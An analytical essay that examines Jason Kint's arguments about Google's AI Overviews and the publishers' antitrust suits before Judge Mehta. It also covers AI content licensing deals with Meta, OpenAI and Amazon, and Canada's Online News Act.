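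Kint objected that the order covers only future use, not "the vast amount of protected content already forcefully taken" for training. That is true, and an opt-out cannot remove an article from a model already trained on it. But the CMA was regulating Google's power in search, and whether Google owes anyone for past training is mainly a copyright question. Kint assumes the answer when he calls the content "forcefully taken."

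Other publishers complained that they can't tell whether opting out would help them. Stuart Forrest, formerly of Bauer Media, told Digiday that Google reports how often a site appears in AI features but not how many people click. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters Digital, said the decision would be quick with enough data. An opt-out is therefore of little use until publishers get the click data Kint asked for. Forrest also fears that Google will cite low take-up as proof that publishers are happy.

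In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, the competition scholars Cohen and Davies (2026) argue that the CMA's remedy, then still a proposal, was aimed at the wrong problem. In their view, the harm is that Google keeps readers on its own page. An opt-out changes whose articles go into the summary, but the summary still appears. If one newspaper refuses, Google can summarise another's account of the same event, and the reader still has no reason to click. Sites cited in AI Overviews also get more clicks than those that aren't, so each publisher has a reason to stay in. Davies discloses that he worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022.

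This is awkward for Kint, who himself says the problem is substitution. Cohen and Davies seem right about football results or how to boil an egg, since hundreds of sites have the answer. Their argument is weaker for an exclusive investigation, which Google might struggle to replace. An opt-out could also help publishers bargain, as the CMA says it will, but only if enough of them are prepared to use it.

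### Publishers before Judge Mehta

Kint has put more hope in the American courts, where Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, has handled nearly all the relevant proceedings. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. The Justice Department then proposed remedies, including one that would have let publishers refuse AI Overviews and still appear in Search. Kint wrote in August 2025 that without such safeguards Google would "keep publishers in handcuffs".

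Mehta rejected the proposal on 2 September 2025. He accepted that publishers had little choice but to let Google crawl their sites, but wrote that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it", Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported. He also thought the proposal fell well outside the case.

Kint now quotes that opinion to support his position. Mehta did write that leaving Google's index is "not a tenable choice", but Kint doesn't mention that Mehta rejected the remedy, or why. The reason is embarrassing for the head of a publishers' association, although the government was responsible for choosing its witnesses.

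Google appealed the monopoly ruling in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed the remedies in February, Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported.

Ten days after the remedies opinion, Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, became the first major US publisher to sue Google over AI summaries, according to Reuters' *Rolling Stone, Billboard owner Penske sues Google over AI overviews* (2025). Chegg, an education technology company, had already filed a similar suit. Penske accused Google of breaking the old bargain of pages for visitors, a "fundamental fair exchange". PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026) lists three legal theories in Penske's February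 brief:

- Coercive reciprocal dealing: Google used its power to make publishers supply content in return for search traffic.
- Tying: Google made access to one product conditional on accepting another.
- Monopoly maintenance: Google used the content to protect its hold on search.

Google replied that Penske's theory would bar any improvement to Search that reduced Penske's traffic. Its lawyers wrote in a filing, quoted by the regulatory news service MLex, that disappointment over lost visits "cannot be converted into a cognizable antitrust theory".

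In March 2026 Mehta had already dismissed a related suit by two owners of local newspapers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich. He found that they lacked standing and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). Kint leaves this ruling out of his August 2026 essay too.

Kint attended the Penske hearing on 25 August 2026 and came away encouraged. By his account, Judge Mehta said the situation "all seems really unfair" and that Google had improved its product "on the backs of the publishers". The judge also said that product improvements were not immune from antitrust scrutiny and that a market was forming for content to feed AI systems. Google's lawyers dismissed the old bargain as a "vague historical course of dealing".

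Five weeks later, on 30 September, Mehta dismissed both suits. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

His main reason was that reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and the publishers had described only an expectation that Google would send them readers. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, quotes him as adding, "It is simply how a general search engine works." According to Singh, the tying claims failed for two reasons. Google never promised publishers any particular amount of traffic, so it could not have made that traffic conditional on anything. Mehta also saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product, and tying requires two separate products.

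That second ground is uncomfortably similar to one of Kint's own demands. He wants regulators to treat AI Overviews as part of the search monopoly, but Penske needed them to be a separate product.

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google reuses without paying, but that antitrust law can't substitute for legislation when innovation does economic harm. He did not decide whether Google had infringed anyone's copyright.

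The publishers lost in 2026 on the law, so more traffic data would not have changed the result. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. The lack of publisher witnesses had mattered in 2025. Kint was right that publishers have no realistic way to leave Google, but he was wrong to take the judge's agreement on that point as a sign that they would win.

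Penske and Chegg would normally have had 30 days to appeal, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that either had appealed. Kint's essay predates the ruling, so it doesn't address the ruling's reasoning, but it suggests a different case. He wrote that the real issue was Google using its search monopoly to distort the market for content that AI companies need.

Singh makes a similar argument based on Google's power as a buyer. Google acquires articles both to list them in Search and to feed its AI, and publishers can't supply them for Search without also supplying them for AI. This argument avoids the question of whether Search and AI Overviews are separate products for the person searching. Singh thinks the government is better equipped than publishers to bring such a case.

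## Licensing deals, Meta and laws that force bargaining

Kint sees licensing deals as evidence that some AI companies will pay for journalism. In August 2025 he cited News Corp's and The Guardian's deals while demanding that Google pay too. But he doubts that individual deals can fix the market, because each publisher still negotiates alone with a much stronger buyer.

In November 2025 Kint wrote that licensing must be "the rule, not the exception", and that early negotiations would set a price floor. The second claim is optimistic, because an early deal can just as easily cap prices if the next buyer points to it and offers the same or less.

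He says much less about the terms of particular contracts. He seems not to have commented publicly on the Times's agreement with Amazon, which Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) described as the paper's first with an AI company. The agreement covers news, the Times's cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. This is good evidence for Kint's side, since the Times has sold one technology company a licence for AI uses while suing OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity for using its work without one.

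Kint has praised Microsoft's content marketplace, which pays publishers according to how much AI products use their work. The Associated Press, People Inc. and USA Today Co. had joined by early November 2025. He told Digiday that the scheme showed "actual bargaining happening between both sides" and that Microsoft was acknowledging that publishers deserve to be paid. The Associated Press's chief revenue officer was more cautious, calling it "very early days and experimental". Microsoft still relies on fair use in its court fight with the Times, so it evidently doesn't accept that it owes every publisher payment.

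DCN's research staff describe the market more neutrally than its chief executive does. In *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, Price (2026) sees one-off negotiations turning into a marketplace and raises hard questions about how to measure the value of content and who gets to define the terms.

### Why an AI company might not pay

Kint's September 2026 essay takes an argument from the publishers' motion about why voluntary deals may not be enough. Every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would rather take it for free and hope that others pay. Kint calls this "a true prisoner's dilemma", in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

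Suppose, for example, that journalism is worth 10 to each of two AI companies and costs 12 to fund. If both pay, each spends 6 and gains 4. If only one pays, it spends 12 on something worth 10 and loses 2, while the other gets 10 for free. If neither pays, there is no journalism and both get 0.

| What one company gains | If the other pays | If the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 4 | −2 |
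| It doesn't pay, but can still copy the journalism | 10 | 0 |
| It doesn't pay, and publishers can shut it out | 0 | 0 |

If a company expects its rival to pay, it gets 4 by paying and 10 by refusing. If it expects the rival to refuse, it loses 2 by paying and gets 0 by refusing. Refusing is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so neither pays. The journalism goes unfunded, although it costs 12 and is worth 20 to the two companies combined.

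If publishers can shut out a company that doesn't pay, a company that refuses while its rival pays gets 0 instead of 10. A company that expects its rival to pay should now pay too. This makes payment possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a company that expects its rival to refuse would still lose 2 by paying alone. A contract that takes effect only when both have signed would remove that risk.

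In the real market, unlike in the example, readers and advertisers also fund journalism, so newsrooms don't all close when AI companies refuse to pay. That probably makes free-riding more tempting, since a company can keep taking articles for years before the reporting it relies on disappears.

Some AI companies do pay, though. Press Gazette lists OpenAI deals with more than a dozen publishers, including News Corp and The Washington Post. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had signed none by August 2026. Anthropic's lack of deals is roughly the free-riding the publishers describe, but the simple version of the game doesn't explain why OpenAI pays. One likely reason is that OpenAI gets a direct feed it couldn't easily get otherwise. An OpenAI spokesperson told Digiday that publishing partners supply this feed, which ChatGPT uses to show summaries, quotes and links.

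A lot therefore depends on whether publishers can keep others from using their content. A court ruling against fair use would help them do so by law, which is why the argument belongs in the Times case. Blocking crawlers is less reliable. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, puts the business of reselling scraped content at an estimated $1 billion and says very little of that money reaches newsrooms. A publisher that blocks Meta's crawler could also still end up in Meta's answers. Kint says that, according to evidence in the government's case against Google, Meta pays for access to Google's daily scraping so that Meta's AI can use it for grounding.

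### Google's offers to UK publishers

Publishers face a similar dilemma among themselves. Ponsford (2026) reports in *The prisoner's dilemma* that Google has offered most major UK news publishers confidential deals covering training, grounding and AI Mode. At industry events, most publishers agree that they should unite and demand a fair payment model for everyone, but many then sign privately. An adviser to publishers told Ponsford that there was "no upside to saying no", because a competitor that signs gets the cash and a little traffic anyway.

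Kint told Ponsford that Google was trying to "buy some friends" while regulators accuse it of abusing its monopoly. He called the offers "the same playbook" as Google News Showcase, a programme launched in 2020 that pays publishers to appear in part of Google News. He also objects that Google avoids putting a price on the content itself by folding content rights into larger deals. He thinks Google's margins would suffer if it had to pay everyone.

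There is decent evidence for this. When Google announced its first AI deals, it said it was paying for "extended display rights" and delivery methods. Ponsford (2025) pointed out in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that Google didn't mention licensing. Penrose, in *‘Renting your enemy’*, counts more than 2,000 Google contracts with news outlets in five years and presents them as a way to avoid regulatory pressure. Showcase payments were also most generous in Australia, where lawmakers had pushed Google hardest.

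Google describes the new programme, News AI, as a commercial partnership that pays for enhanced content rights and specialised delivery. The company says more than 200 publications have joined and that it continues to renew Showcase agreements.

Kint's advice to publishers is less clear than his criticism. He told Ponsford that a handful of deals would not stop Google from abusing its market power, but he accepted that very few publishers would refuse to sign. Many include the Showcase money in their annual budgets and would probably have to lay off newsroom staff without it.

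He also said that suing Google instead would mean "hundreds of millions" in legal costs. This looks much too high. People Inc. spent $4 million on its advertising technology case against Google in the third quarter of 2025, according to Digiday, and expected to keep spending at that rate, which would take more than 12 years to reach $200 million. People Inc.'s parent company hopes to recover hundreds of millions. Still, few local papers could afford $4 million a quarter.

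The deals run for two years, and Press Gazette understands that they include clauses in which publishers agree not to sue. Ponsford warns that the deals could also make the UK's new opt-out largely irrelevant if most publishers sign away that right before they can use it. One publisher that planned to sign was reassured that it could leave with 90 days' notice.

Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's publisher partnerships for 13 years, thinks publishers should block crawlers together and sell subscriptions to an API, an interface that lets software request articles directly. He is trying to create the last row of the table above. Unlike Kint, he would base the business on access rather than copyright, so it wouldn't depend on how Judge Stein rules. It would probably work better against OpenAI than against Google, because publishers can hardly block Google's main crawler.

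### Canada's Online News Act

Kint would rather have the law make platforms negotiate with publishers. In *Goals scored*, Kint (2026) argues that Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, has proved that a news bargaining law works. Google now pays about $100 million a year (in Canadian dollars) to support journalism there. A family-owned publisher in Alberta gets roughly $28,000 of it and calls the money a "gamechanger", and a mid-sized outlet in Quebec reports receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars.

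Kint likes that the Canadian and Australian laws require platforms to negotiate in good faith with individual publishers, rather than setting a price for journalism or clicks. A publisher with a strong brand can bargain for itself, while others can take a share based on something easy to count, such as how many journalists they employ. He thinks this also keeps politicians from choosing which newspapers get money. He sees the laws as a temporary measure until competition cases against the platforms take effect.

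The strongest reply is that Canada didn't end up with much bargaining. *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (Crabbe-Field, Sivarajah and colleagues, 2025) traces how Google lobbied for a cap on what it could owe and for the right to deal with publishers collectively. Canada agreed to both. The paper concludes that the final regulations effectively turned a bargaining law into a regulated fund. Large publishers welcomed the money but regretted losing their exclusive content deals with Google.

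Kint partly concedes this when he writes that Canada has "broadly adopted" payment by number of journalists, but then his evidence doesn't support his headline. Canada has shown that a government can get Google to pay a fixed sum every year, which is a real achievement. But since most publishers don't negotiate a price under a fund, Canada's example doesn't show that they get a better price when the law makes platforms negotiate.

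Australia is closer to the model Kint describes. He complains, fairly, that American reporters covered Facebook's news block there but lost interest once payments began. His own account also stops early, before Meta decided not to renew its deals with news organisations. UTS's *AI's news coup*, written after OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, describes that decision as recent.

Meta responded to the Canadian law by blocking all news on Facebook and Instagram. Kint calls this "retaliation over participation" and says it was not evidence that the law failed.

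The timing supports the word "retaliation", since Columbia Journalism Review says Meta acted immediately after the law passed and had briefly done the same in Australia in 2021. But Meta was already losing interest in news when the Canadian law passed. Dropping news was an easy way to avoid paying, and the law allowed it.

Crabbe-Field and colleagues found that Meta's exit devastated many small publishers and those serving language minorities. Kint cites the same kinds of publisher as evidence that the law succeeded. He acknowledges that the block eliminated their Facebook traffic, but he never subtracts that loss from the money Google pays. The $28,000 from Google may not make up for the loss at an outlet that found most of its readers on Facebook.

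Kint wants lawmakers to strengthen these laws against retaliation but doesn't say how. Crabbe-Field and colleagues suggest "must-carry" provisions, which would stop a platform from dropping news to avoid paying for it. They also expect the fight over compensation to move from social media to AI chatbots. That could help publishers, because chatbots need current news, while Facebook seems to manage without it in Canada.

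### "The deals simply are not happening"

Meta says the Canadian law inhibits its AI licensing deals. Kint responds that there has been no surge of voluntary deals from Meta in the United States, which has no such law. "The deals simply are not happening," he wrote on 26 February 2026.

On 5 December 2025, Meta announced partnerships that let its AI assistant draw on current news stories. *Meta partners with news outlets to expand AI content* (2025) lists CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, People and USA Today among the partners.

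Five days after Kint's essay, news broke of a much larger deal between Meta and News Corp. Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta will pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta can fetch new articles for users of its AI products and train on other material, such as archives. Both companies confirmed a multi-year deal, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

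Kint could defend the milder half of his claim, since a handful of partners may not amount to a "surge". He also qualified the claim by saying that Meta and Google had tied content licensing to the rest of their businesses to avoid setting a clear precedent for paying for journalism. This describes Google's deals well, but it is a poor description of Meta's deal with News Corp, which reportedly covers both training and retrieval and sets a price. Meta's staff once had fears about licensing a single book, but the company has now paid a publisher for training material.

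The deals also weaken his answer to Meta about Canada. Meta has signed publishers in the United States and France and licensed British content from News Corp, but none of the partners in Press Gazette's list is Canadian. That would be consistent with the law deterring Meta, but also with Meta preferring large publishers in large markets or withholding deals to press Canada to repeal the law.

### Who gets paid, and how much

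Most contracts are confidential, so the known amounts come largely from leaks. PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*, for example, repeats figures from The Wall Street Journal. The payments below are for different products, from old archives to live articles.

| Who receives the money | Who pays | Reported amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50m a year | Roush |
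| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250m over five years | TheWrap |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year | PYMNTS |
| Publishers that OpenAI approached by 2024 | OpenAI | Usually $1m to $5m a year offered | Press Gazette |
| The Guardian and the Financial Times | Google | Single-figure millions a year | Ponsford |
| A family-owned publisher in Alberta | Google, under Canada's law | About $28,000 a year | Kint |

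If these reports are right, News Corp could receive around $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together. That is more than Google pays, after currency conversion, to support journalism in all of Canada. The comparison strongly supports Kint's view that separate deals leave bargaining power unequal, though the inequality here is as much between publishers as between publishers and platforms, and News Corp, one of the largest members of his own association, benefits greatly from it.

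OpenAI's choice of licensing partners adds to the gap. Chinnappa told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces.

Prices for the largest AI licensing deals have held up better than some publishers feared. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said in December 2024 that the value of AI deals was "plummeting". Fifteen months later, the Journal wrote that the size of Meta's deal reflected the growing value technology companies place on news. The Journal's owner, News Corp, has an interest in that being true.

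Company accounts from 2026 also suggest that AI licensing income is becoming noticeable, but they combine it with other income. USA Today Co. reported that its "other" digital revenue rose 125.6% from a year earlier, or nearly $19 million, to $33.75 million in the first quarter, according to Digiday. AI partnerships must account for some of the increase, but the category also includes syndication and affiliate income, such as commissions on sales. The New York Times reported higher licensing revenue in the same quarter but didn't specifically credit AI.

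Kint appears to have made no public statement about Perplexity, which News Corp is also suing. Perplexity has nonetheless made one of the more specific offers to publishers. The Star's *Perplexity to let publishers share in revenue from AI searches* (2025) reported that in August 2025 it set aside $42.5 million to share with them. AdExchanger's *Why News Corp is both suing and collaborating with AI companies* says that publishers would get 80% of subscription revenue from Comet, Perplexity's web browser. When Digiday asked eight companies in Perplexity's publisher programme what they were earning, five declined to answer and two didn't reply in time.

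For publishers too small to attract an offer, a shared licence may be the more realistic route. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that generative AI is repeating the dynamics of search and social media on a much larger scale, and Pachal says buyers still set the price. The Internet Licensing Collective is one attempt to change that, by licensing publishers' content for AI search as a group. Its first customer, signed in November 2026, was Yahoo rather than Google or OpenAI (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).
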